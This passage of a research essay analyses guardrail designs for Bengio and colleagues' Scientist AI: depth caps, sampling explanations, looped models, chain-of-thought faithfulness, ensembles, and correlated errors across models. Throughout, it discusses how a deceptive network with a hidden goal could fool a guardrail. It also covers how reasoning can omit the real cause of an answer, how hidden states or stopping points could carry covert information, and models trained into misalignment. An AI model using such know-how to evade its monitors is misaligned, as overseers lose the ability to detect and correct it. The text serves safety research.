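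Checking written work requires much less serial depth than producing it. A network can check all the lines of a 500-line formal proof in parallel, testing whether each follows from the earlier ones. A shallow Predictor might therefore verify a proof that it could never have found, which suits a design in which the Explainer supplies the proof.

A cap on serial depth, whether or not it allows short written steps, hurts performance most on questions about what an intelligent opponent will do, because the network may have to consider a move, the reply, and the reply to that. Guardrails often face such questions. For example, a 100-layer guardrail might have to judge an action that another AI system chose after a million layer steps of reasoning. If that system doesn't supply its reasoning, or supplies a false version, the guardrail has to foresee any harm in about 100 steps. A cap meant to keep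 the guardrail honest could therefore also make it miss the harm.

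## Extra computation at answer time

Designers could keep a shallow guardrail from missing harms by making the network deeper or by having the system do more work on a hard query before it answers. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose the second approach for Scientist AI and compare it to the look-ahead search in the Go program AlphaGo and to the written reasoning of language models. The extra work should make answers more accurate, but it also gives a hidden optimizer more computation to use.

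### Why a single pass leaves error

A one-pass network uses the same weights for every query. Training finds weights that do well on average, so the network's answer to a particular query is usually worse than the best it could have given. This difference is called the amortization gap.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the gap in networks that infer hidden variables from an image. For each image, the network outputs a set of bell curves that approximates the posterior over those variables. Cremer and colleagues then searched for the best bell curves for that one image, and stopped only when about 1,000 further adjustments had brought no improvement. The network's error splits into two parts:

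total gap = approximation gap + amortization gap

The approximation gap is the error that remains with the best bell curves, because the true posterior has a different shape. The amortization gap is the additional error that arises because the network doesn't find those curves. The table gives both in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Images | Total gap | Amortization gap | Share due to amortization |
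|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.77 | 1.34 | 48% |
| Clothing | 7.28 | 4.22 | 58% |
| Simplified photographs | 52.22 | 37.47 | 72% |

A larger network cut the amortization gap to 1.11 for digits and 3.09 for clothing, so extra size helped but did not close it.

A network that outputs a single probability can express any answer up to rounding, so it has almost no approximation gap. Nearly all its error comes from amortization, and more computation on the query could in principle remove that error.

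### Correcting an estimate step by step

Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, trained networks to improve an estimate repeatedly. Each correction follows the rule

λ(t+1) = f(∇L(t), λ(t))

where λ(t) is the list of numbers that describes the estimate after t corrections, such as the centres and widths of the bell curves. L is a score that rises as the estimate gets closer to the posterior, and ∇L shows how changing each number would change the score. The network f reads both and outputs the next estimate. An ordinary one-pass network is equivalent to making a single correction.

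On news articles, repeated correction lowered the perplexity from 323 to 285. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among.) On handwritten digits, the gain was only 0.3 nats out of 84. Training with more corrections gave better results, up to 16, the most that Marino and colleagues tried. Each correction requires running the network once and calculating the score's slope. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) describes hybrid methods that save some of this work by starting from a one-pass estimate.

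Step-by-step correction deliberately optimizes a score, but the designers choose the form of that score, and ordinary code can compute it after every step. The code could reject any correction that made the score worse, so a hidden aim could affect only the choice among estimates with similar scores. However, computing the score requires a model that gives the probability of the data for each setting of the hidden variables. For most questions put to Scientist AI, those probabilities would have to come from the Predictor, so the check would not be independent of the network it was checking.

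### Averaging over explanations

Scientist AI's own method is to average over the Explainer's suggestions. For a question y with context x, the procedure that Bengio and colleagues describe in the 2026 paper works as follows:

1. The Explainer proposes a small set of relevant statements and, if useful, an order for considering them.
2. The Predictor estimates the probability that the first statement is true. A program draws "true" or "false" with that probability, adds the result to the context, and moves on to the next statement.
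3. Given x and all the drawn truth values, the Predictor estimates the probability of y.
4. The program repeats this N times, with new draws and perhaps new statements, and averages the results.

In symbols, the answer is

(1/N) × Σ Q(y | x, z_i)

where z_i is the set of statements and truth values in the i-th sample.

Suppose the question is whether a batch of vaccine will spoil on its way to a clinic, and the Explainer proposes the statement "the refrigeration will fail". The Predictor gives this a probability of 10%. It also estimates that the vaccine has a 60% chance of spoiling if the refrigeration fails and a 2% chance if it doesn't. The weighted average is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.078, or 7.8%. With one statement, the program can compute this exactly. With many statements, there are too many combinations of truth values to compute it exactly, so the program has to sample.

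Because Scientist AI treats a claim as something that was said, not as a fact, the Explainer must also include the content of any claim in the query. If the context records that the manufacturer called its refrigerators completely reliable, "the refrigerators are completely reliable" must be one of the statements the Predictor judges.

A real Predictor's probabilities are not perfectly consistent, so the statements the Explainer proposes can change the answer. It therefore matters whether anyone can verify them.

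### How many samples a small risk needs

Sampling adds an error of its own. Suppose that each sampled explanation settles the question completely, so that the Predictor answers either 0 or 1 each time. If the true probability is p, the typical error after N independent samples is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

For a risk of 1%, 100 samples give an error of about one percentage point, which is as large as the risk itself. About 37% of the time, none of the 100 samples shows any harm, and the estimate is zero. Reducing the error to a tenth of the true value takes

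N = (1 − p) / (0.1² × p) = 0.99 / 0.0001 = 9,900

samples. A risk of 1 in 100,000 would take about 10 million.

If each sample involves five statements, it needs six Predictor calls, so 9,900 samples need 59,400 calls. Because the samples can run in parallel, the whole calculation could take little longer than one sample. A cap on total arithmetic would therefore restrict this method, but a cap on serial depth would barely affect it.

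Explanations that only shift the probability need far fewer samples. If half of them put the risk at 0.5% and half at 1.5%, the average is still 1%, but 25 samples are enough to estimate it with an error of a tenth of its value. Well-chosen statements can also make random sampling unnecessary. If harm occurs only when a particular valve fails, the program can replace thousands of samples with three queries: the probability that the valve fails, the probability of harm if it fails, and the probability of harm if it holds.

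Taking more samples does not correct errors in the Predictor's probabilities. If the Predictor assigns valve failure a probability of 0.1% when the posterior is 1%, the final estimate will be about ten times too low no matter how many samples the program takes. A guardrail that reported only its sampling error would make this estimate look very precise.

### Sampling reasoning in proportion to its probability

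In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) tested a related method on ordinary language models. They treated a model's chain of thought as an unknown explanation Z that links a question X to an answer Y. When the answer is known, as in training, a chain's posterior probability is proportional to P(X, Z, Y), the probability of the whole text. A language model can easily calculate this for one chain, but sampling chains in proportion to their posterior probability is much harder because the number of possible chains is enormous.

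Hu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each chain with a probability proportional to its score. Standard reinforcement learning favours the chains with the highest scores. On the simple task of producing random whole numbers from 0 to 100, reinforcement learning that rewarded every valid number equally led to mostly valid numbers, but some remained far more common than others. GFlowNet training made the valid numbers almost equally common.

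The main test was addition and subtraction by a 6-billion-parameter model with a calculator that handled only two numbers at a time. The training problems contained three or four numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
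| Reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

The gain depended on how much labelled data was available. In another test, the model judged whether sentences about films were objective or subjective by sampling ten chains and taking a majority vote. With 10 labelled examples, it scored 71.4%, compared with 64.3% for supervised fine-tuning. With 50 examples, supervised fine-tuning scored slightly higher, 89.7% to 87.7%.

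Like other amortized inference, this method moves much of the computation for sampling into training, as *Proof Flow* (2024) notes. But the film test still required ten chains and ten answers for each item. The training also leaves the model's knowledge unchanged, so it doesn't correct miscalibrated probabilities, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

In the arithmetic test, reinforcement learning produced chains that scored highly but were meaningless and didn't even use the calculator correctly. This suggests a danger in searching for the highest-scoring explanation. Suppose one explanation in 1,000 is false but gets the top score. A system that samples 1,000 explanations and keeps the highest-scoring one will choose a false one about 63% of the time, while a system that averages them will give the false one about a thousandth of the weight.

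The 2025 plan by Bengio and colleagues has a similar weakness if designers apply it carelessly. It would train the system to find short explanations that reduce uncertainty about an answer, and a false explanation can do that as well as a true one. The plan also requires the statements in an explanation to be jointly probable, which should exclude most false explanations if the probabilities are accurate.

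### Loops in hidden activations

A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times, can do extra work without writing anything down. *LoopCD* (2026) gives the number of layers that such a network computes as

p + k × d + l

where p layers come before the loop, l come after it, and the k layers in the loop run d times. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, has two layers before the loop, four in it and two after it. With 32 loops, its 8 stored layers do the work of 132.

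According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), Huginn improved on reasoning benchmarks with up to 50 loops, at which point it used as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter model. Each loop adds delay and, with standard caching, requires more memory. *Solve the Loop* (2026) cites a report that training a looped model can take as much computation as training an ordinary model ten times its size.

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) estimated the benefit of looping from 116 training runs. Running a block of layers r times was equivalent to having about r^0.46 distinct blocks. Four loops therefore took four times as much computation as one but were equivalent to only about 1.9 distinct blocks. A 410-million-parameter model with four loops predicted text as well as an ordinary 580-million-parameter model, but took as much computation to train as an ordinary one-billion-parameter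 model. Looped models did better on reasoning benchmarks in earlier comparisons that the paper cites, matching or beating ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation.

Other designs compute in hidden states. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* describes Coconut, a form of latent reasoning that uses the last hidden state as the next input. Energy-based models assign a learned score, called an energy, to possible states and generally look for states with low energy. *NRGPT* (2025) builds such a language model and proves that, under certain conditions, its computation steadily lowers the energy. The versions that meet those conditions don't always perform best, so designers may have to choose between accuracy and a search that is easy to describe.

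Energy-based models come closest to the kind of optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues worried about, because they search at answer time using a criterion learned in training. An auditor can record the energy at each step, but a falling energy shows only that the search is working, not that the learned criterion is the right one.

Hidden states can also carry far more information than written tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits. A hidden state of 8,192 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 131,072 bits, or about 8,400 times as much. The extra capacity may help a network track several possibilities at once, but it gives an auditor thousands of numbers to check instead of a sentence.

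### Whether written reasoning reflects the computation

Readable steps help an auditor only if they relate to how the network reached its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested this on 16 models by removing one step at a time from their written reasoning. If the answer stayed the same, the step was not necessary. The test also presented each step alone to see whether it was enough to recover the answer.

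Most general-purpose models wrote largely decorative steps. o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason using reinforcement learning, did much better. On five of six tasks, 74% to 88% of its steps were necessary, and at most 2% were sufficient alone, but on medical questions only 24% were necessary. Training for reasoning didn't always help. Grok-4's reasoning mode scored lower than its ordinary mode when judging whether a review was positive.

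A written reasoning step can be unnecessary without being misleading. A model can judge a simple film review without writing any steps, and it may be able to reconstruct a missing line of arithmetic from the lines around it. A step the model does need may still leave out the real reason for its answer. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

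METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, responded that such hints were too easy, because a model could use them without writing anything down. When METR made the hints complicated enough to require written work, the reasoning nearly always revealed them. This suggests that written reasoning is most informative when a task is too hard for a single pass, which would explain why greater depth could make written reasoning less useful for monitoring. All these models are well behind current models.

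The Explainer's statements have an advantage over an ordinary chain of thought, because the scaffold can test how each one affects the answer. In the vaccine example, changing "the refrigeration will fail" from true to false lowers the risk from 60% to 2%, so the statement matters. If the change made no difference, the statement would be irrelevant to the answer, at least in that context. The scaffold can also compare the averaged answer with the Predictor's direct one. A direct answer of 2% would conflict with the average of 7.8%, although this wouldn't show which was wrong.

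In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that training will penalize explanations that look plausible but don't support their conclusions, because the probabilities will be inconsistent. They accept that some of the network's beliefs may not be expressible in words and may never appear in an explanation. The 60% in the vaccine example still comes from a hidden pass. The 2025 paper compares such answers to a physicist's quick sense of how water will flow, which the physicist may be unable to put into words. An auditor can ask for a more detailed explanation of the 60%, but each new explanation ends in more numbers from hidden passes.

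### Budgets, early stopping and a ban on hidden loops

A fixed budget gives every query the same number of loops or samples. Auditors can calculate the maximum depth and amount of computation in advance, and observers can't infer anything about the answer from the time taken. The drawback is that a budget large enough for hard queries wastes computation on easy ones. Suppose that 90 queries need two loops each and ten need 32. Giving every query 32 loops takes 3,200 loops, while stopping each query when it is finished takes 500. A fixed budget of five loops per query also takes 500, but leaves all ten hard queries unfinished.

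Early stopping saves computation but requires a way to decide when to stop. *RecurTrace* (2026) trains a small component to predict whether another loop would improve the result. A hidden agent that could influence this component might end the calculation before it revealed a risk. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes a model that stops when its internal state has almost ceased to change. Ordinary code can check that condition, but a network can also settle on a wrong answer. The number of loops can also carry information. Someone who can see which of 32 stopping points the network used gets up to five extra bits per answer.

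Stopping early is particularly risky when a guardrail is sampling yes-or-no explanations. Suppose the true risk is 2% and the scaffold approves an action as soon as the running average falls below 1%. The first sample would show no harm 98% of the time, and the scaffold would then approve the action immediately. Even if it had to take 100 samples first, there would be a 13% chance that none of them showed harm. The scaffold should fix the number of samples beforehand or use a statistical test designed for repeated checks.

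A ban on hidden loops forces longer reasoning into written steps. It would probably do little harm to general prediction. When Schwethelm and colleagues compared networks with the same depth and training computation, ordinary networks predicted text slightly better than looped ones. However, ordinary networks need more memory to store their distinct layers. The ban may also worsen performance more on reasoning tasks than on general prediction.

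A ban on loops doesn't limit hidden computation unless designers also cap the number of layers. An ordinary network with 132 distinct layers computes as many layers as Huginn does with 32 loops. Loops do let people add depth after training by changing a setting, and going from 32 loops to 50 would take Huginn from 132 layers to 204. Auditors should therefore cap the number of layers the network computes, whether or not it reuses them.

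The best compromise for a guardrail may be a fixed-depth Predictor and a scaffold that uses extra computation for more explanations. Hard queries would then get more work without longer hidden calculations, and people could check the resulting statements and probabilities. This would help least with judgements that are hard to put into words, such as recognising from vibration readings that a machine is about to fail.

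## Disagreement among independently trained networks

More samples can't correct a biased Predictor, so designers could instead train several networks separately (an ensemble), ask them all the same question, and have the scaffold compare their answers.

### Why accidental goals should differ

The case for an ensemble as a defence against hidden agency has four steps:

1. On questions like those in training, the data and the training objective fix the answer, so all well-trained networks give roughly the same one.
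2. They don't fix an accidental goal, because a goal that never changes the answers in training never changes the score. Which goal a network acquires, if any, depends on chance details such as its random initial weights and the order of its training examples.
3. Networks from separate training runs should therefore have different goals, and many may have none.
4. Different goals call for different false answers, so when a goal affects an answer, the networks should disagree.

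Michael Cohen, a co-author of both Scientist AI papers, made a similar argument in 2021 in the discussion of the post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Deceptive models may all follow the same strategy of predicting well until a false prediction serves their goals, but if their goals differ, they have to make different false predictions.

If one training run in 100 produces a bad network and the runs are independent, the chance that all five networks in an ensemble are bad is one in ten billion. But the chance that at least one is bad is about 5%, compared with 1% for a single network. The benefit of using an ensemble therefore depends on how the scaffold combines the answers.

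The fourth step is weaker for a network that outputs only a probability, because its answer can only err by being too high or too low. If five networks had unrelated goals, and each was equally likely to push an answer up or down, all five would push the same way one time in 16. The third step fails if something common to every training run produces the goal.

Scientist AI relies mainly on a different kind of diversity. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose a single network that generates many theories, in contrast to earlier work on distributions over networks. They also suggest that a second instance of Scientist AI could check the first. An instance with the same weights would share any hidden goal, so the second instance would need its own training run to protect against one. The safety guarantee in the 2026 paper covers a single Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave deployments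 with several interacting Predictors to future work.

### Measuring disagreement

Suppose five networks estimate the probability that an action will cause harm as 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.60. The mean is 0.136 and the median is 0.02. The simplest measure of disagreement is the spread, here a standard deviation of 0.23.

Another measure uses entropy, the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question in bits:

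H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

The disagreement is the entropy of the mean answer minus the mean entropy of the separate answers:

H(0.136) − (4 × H(0.02) + H(0.60)) / 5 ≈ 0.57 − 0.31 ≈ 0.27 bits

If all five networks had output 0.136, the mean would be the same but the disagreement would be zero. Five outputs of 0.5 would also give zero, because the outputs are uncertain but identical. Disagreement reaches its maximum of one bit when half the networks output 0 and half output 1.

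Neither measure works well for rare catastrophes. If four networks put a risk at 1 in 100,000 and the fifth at 1 in 1,000, the entropy measure is only about 0.0004 bits, even though the fifth estimate is a hundred times the others. The scaffold should therefore measure the spread in log-odds, as Scientist AI's guardrail does for added risk.

### Mean, median or maximum

Suppose the guardrail blocks any action with an estimated risk of 10% or more. The table shows its decision on the five estimates above. It also shows how many networks would have to be bad, if the others answered correctly, to get an action with a true risk of 12% approved or one with a true risk of 2% blocked.

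| Rule | Combined estimate | Decision | Bad networks needed to hide a 12% risk | Bad networks needed to block a 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.136 | Block | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 0.02 | Approve | 3 | 3 |
| Maximum | 0.60 | Block | 5 | 1 |

The median protects against one or two bad networks in either direction, but it also discards a correct warning from a single network. The maximum preserves that warning, but it also lets one bad network block everything. With the mean, one bad network can hide a risk just above the limit by outputting zero, which lowers 12% to 9.6%. A 60% risk would still exceed the limit, since the mean would be 48%.

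For a guardrail against catastrophe, the natural choice is to use the highest of the networks' risk estimates, if refusing is safe and has few drawbacks. Designers could reduce the damage from false alarms by sending disputed cases to a person, an idea researchers have explored in formal work on imitation.

### Asking a person when the models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a system that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. It keeps a posterior over possible models of the demonstrator and uses only the leading ones. A model qualifies if its posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, so a smaller α admits more models.

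The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to it. If one model gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.5, the imitator takes A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the demonstrator to act. The imitator therefore never takes an action that any leading model gives zero probability.

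Cohen and colleagues tested this on an invented travel agent with three fussy clients and about half a million possible models of the agent's taste. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. About three steps in eight called for a recommendation, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of recommendations.

If w is the prior probability of the true model, that model stays in the leading set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. For w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, this is 99%. The requests for help also become rarer over time. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

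expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

The sum is finite, so θ must shrink towards zero, but with two actions and the same w and α, the limit is about 5 × 10^19.

Their main theorem bounds the probability of any bad event that would have been unlikely had the demonstrator acted throughout. This bound is also very loose. With the same numbers, it is uninformative even for a single step, unless the event's probability under the demonstrator has more than a million zeros after the decimal point. The theorems prove that such an imitator can exist, but they don't give usable safety figures. They also assume that the true demonstrator is among the models and that designers can choose a suitable α. Cohen and colleagues name both assumptions as weaknesses.

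### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, who had raised the question about minimal circuits, said in reply to Cohen's post that the number of requests could be unmanageable. Suppose there are 1,000 equally plausible models, one is right, and each of the others makes a catastrophic error at a different moment. Each request then eliminates only one bad model, so the system may need 999 requests. If half of the remaining models failed each time, ten would be enough.

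Cohen expected the early stage to be close to the faster case, because most wrong models make ordinary mistakes and fail early. After that, the number of requests would depend on how much more prior weight the deceptive models have than the true one. Christiano thought this ratio could be too large for the method to work. If the models are a trillion bits long, the true one could easily need 100 bits more than a deceptive one, making the ratio about 2^100. Cohen's best guess was that the deceptive model would be longer, for much the same reason Christiano had doubted that the smallest circuit could deceive.

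Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a rule for yes-or-no predictions that makes the dependence explicit. Let δ be the least prior weight the true model could have, and ε the most that all the malign models could have together. The system answers only if the weight on one side exceeds the other by more than ε, or if no surviving model supports the other side. Otherwise, it asks. The number of requests is then roughly

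log(1/ε) + ε/δ

With ε = 1/1,000 and δ = 1/100,000, this is about 110. Christiano accepted the analysis for deterministic humans but noted that the system would also have to run many models instead of one, which could multiply the computation needed to answer by ε/δ. He also asked whether waiting is safe if all the well-behaved systems stop at the same time.

The imitator reduces the posterior weight of any model that makes a detectably false prediction, so that model can't keep causing trouble. But if an ensemble's weights are frozen and the scaffold treats its members equally, one bad network can block answers indefinitely and choose when to do so. Removing it because its released forecasts turned out badly would break Scientist AI's rule of consequence-invariant training, so designers would have to judge it on fixed data instead.

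### A cautious choice among theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that applies similar caution to predictions of harm. They imagine a committee of wise people with different theories, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the right member is in the minority, the committee's average may underestimate the danger. The most worried member's estimate is a safe upper limit because it can't be lower than the right member's.

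Since some theories are more plausible than others, their first rule picks the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The guardrail then uses that theory's harm estimate. In this illustration, it picks B and puts the risk at 50%:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| C | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.010 |

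The ordinary average is 6.4%, and the highest estimate from any single theory is 100%. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent observations from a fixed source, the true risk is no higher than the estimate from this rule. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations required.

Their second rule allows the data to change over time. It takes the highest harm estimate within the same kind of leading set that the imitator uses. With α = 0.05, the set contains A and B, and the estimate is 50%. With α = 0.005, it also contains C, and the estimate is 100%. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior (δ here is the accepted chance of failure), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never below the true risk at any step.

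Keeping several theories helps when more data can't distinguish between them. For example, one theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when the sensors record harm. Both fit the data equally well as long as the sensors work. A guardrail that uses only the second would approve an action that disables the sensors and then hurts someone. With a small enough α, the leading set very probably contains both theories, so the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

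Bengio and colleagues tested both rules in a simple game with ten possible actions. Each action earned a random reward, but a reward above a set limit caused an explosion and ended the game. When α was near zero, the second rule rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was near one, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. At values in between, it performed much like the ordinary average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The game had only 1,024 possible reward patterns, so a computer could check all of them. They list the risk of excessive caution and the difficulty of finding the cautious theory as open problems.

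These theorems assume an exact posterior. For real problems, Bengio and colleagues would train a network to approximate it, and a hidden goal in that network could distort the search for a cautious theory. Hubinger similarly wrote of Cohen's result that most of the danger lies in the ways ordinary training differs from perfect Bayesian updating. An ensemble addresses this problem more directly because it treats each whole network as possibly bad, but no theorem shows that one of its five members is honest.

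### Whether training runs really diverge

Older experiments strongly support the claim that networks can agree on familiar questions and differ on unfamiliar ones. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), Thomas McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, using the same data and changing only the random choices. On familiar material, all 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second, their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

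In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues found in several fields that networks with similar test scores could behave differently on other kinds of data. They called this underspecification because the training data and test scores didn't determine that behavior. For example, networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease did about equally well on ordinary test images, but their performance varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data.

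These networks differed in their shortcuts, which is weaker evidence about goals. A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues bears more directly on goals. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Across ten runs with different random seeds, an average of about 20% of answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned. The shared training data produced this behaviour, so training more networks on it would not have supplied a majority of honest ones.

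Another 2025 experiment, by Alex Cloud and colleagues, suggests that the starting weights matter. A model with a trait such as a fondness for owls or a tendency to give malicious answers generated lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers picked up the trait if both models started from the same base model, but generally not if their base models differed. Designers of an ensemble should therefore give each network its own starting weights, especially if one system generates training examples for all of them.

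### Telling ignorance from a hidden goal

Networks also disagree when the training data don't determine the answer. Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that ordinary training often lets a network assign all its probability to one of several explanations that fit the data equally well. If two explanations make opposite predictions about a new drug, one network may output 0.05 and another 0.95, even though neither has a goal.

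Training towards a posterior should remove disagreement caused only by missing data. If the evidence supports two possible explanations equally, the correct probability for each is 0.5, and every network that matches the posterior gives that answer. When real networks disagree, at least one has approximated the posterior badly, possibly because it has a hidden goal.

Several tests could help to separate a hidden goal from ordinary error:

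- More training on similar synthetic questions should reduce an ordinary error. A hidden goal might survive it.
- Ordinary errors should often scatter in both directions, while a goal should push answers towards one outcome. If a network's errors were equally likely to favour either side, 20 in a row would favour the same side only about once in 500,000 trials.
- The scaffold can ask the same factual question with different stakes. A network that doesn't know how a chemical reacts should be just as wrong in an exam question as in a decision about a factory.
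- The networks can evaluate the same explanation, which shows the statement on which they disagree. People may then be able to settle that statement by experiment.

None of these is conclusive. A badly trained network can underestimate every chemical risk without having a goal, and a capable deceptive one might give the same false answer whatever the stakes. The guardrail can block an action before anyone knows the cause, but designers need to know the cause to decide whether to train the network further or discard it.

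### The price of a second opinion

Training five networks takes about five times as much compute as training one of the same size. If the total compute is fixed, each network gets a fifth of it and approximates the posterior less well, which causes more disagreement. An ensemble could therefore make the system less accurate while making its errors easier to notice.

Answering also takes five times as much computation. The guardrail in the earlier sampling example, which needs 59,400 Predictor calls for one small risk, would need 297,000. The networks can run in parallel, so the delay and the serial depth hardly change. Developers could reduce the computation by training one network to imitate the whole ensemble, but the scaffold would then have to rely on that network's estimate of how much the others disagreed.

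Refusals may be the largest drawback. Suppose each network wrongly rejects 2% of safe actions and misses 10% of dangerous ones, and that these errors are independent. The table shows how often an ensemble of five makes each kind of error.

| Rule | Safe actions blocked | Dangerous actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| One network alone | 2% | 10% |
| Block if any of five objects | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| Block if at least three of five object | 0.008% | 0.9% |

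Blocking an action whenever any network objects gives by far the best protection, but it stops nearly one safe action in ten. With 20 networks, it would stop a third of safe actions. The refusals would also cluster on unfamiliar questions, where networks from separate training runs differ most and where scientists have the most to gain from an answer. Refusing can also be unsafe, since a driving system that stops to ask for help halfway through an emergency manoeuvre may cause the crash it was trying to avoid.

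## Errors that independently trained networks share

The 0.001% figure for dangerous actions that get past all five networks depends on the networks' errors being independent. Software engineers once relied on a similar assumption in N-version programming, where separate teams write the same program and a computer takes a majority vote on the outputs.

### Programs that failed together

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Programs that passed 200 random tests entered the experiment, where each ran on a million more.

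Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program, and the shared faults occurred across both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180°, not only when it is 0°. People can easily make the same mistakes like these without communicating.

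Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them. The original conclusion covered one small program, and was only that voting may help less than it would if the versions failed independently.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Two or more of the 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected. Many had the same geometrical fault. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them.

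Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for over half of all the failures. In the worst trio, at least two programs were wrong together on 419 tests, so voting couldn't help.

### Why hard inputs are enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail on the same inputs even if the teams that write them don't communicate. Of all the programs that teams might write, let θ(x) be the proportion that fail on input x. This proportion is higher for harder inputs. A randomly chosen program fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average of θ(x) over all inputs.

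Now choose two programs independently. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The last step is the definition of variance. Assuming independent failures means ignoring the second term. That term is zero only if every input is equally hard, so programs from separate teams will normally fail together more often than independence predicts.

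If several programs each fail half the time on the same 2% of inputs, independently of one another, and never fail on the rest, each program fails 1% of the time overall. Two programs fail together with probability 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.5%, which is 50 times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent across all inputs. A majority vote among five such programs is no more reliable than a single program. On the hard inputs, there is a 50% chance that at least three of the five fail, so the vote also fails 1% of the time overall.

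The same arithmetic applies to an ensemble of guardrails. Suppose each of five networks misses 10% of dangerous actions, a random half of the hardest fifth. All five then miss the same 0.6% of dangerous actions, compared with 0.001% if their errors were fully independent. Blocking an action when any network flags it still works much better than using one network, but requiring flags from three networks would let through 10% of dangerous actions, the same as a single network.

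Testing can make the networks' errors overlap more. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may leave the programs less diverse. Designers who test five networks on the same questions could correct the errors those questions reveal but leave all five with the same undetected errors.

For hidden agency, θ(x) can be the proportion of training runs that produce a network whose goal leads it to answer query x falsely. If nearly every run produces the same goal, θ is close to 1 on the queries where that goal leads to a false answer, and five networks give little more protection than one.

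### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 349 models on one leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% for random choices. Across 71 models on another leaderboard, it was 60% against 33%. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

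More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared companies and architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a measure that also uses the models' probabilities:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

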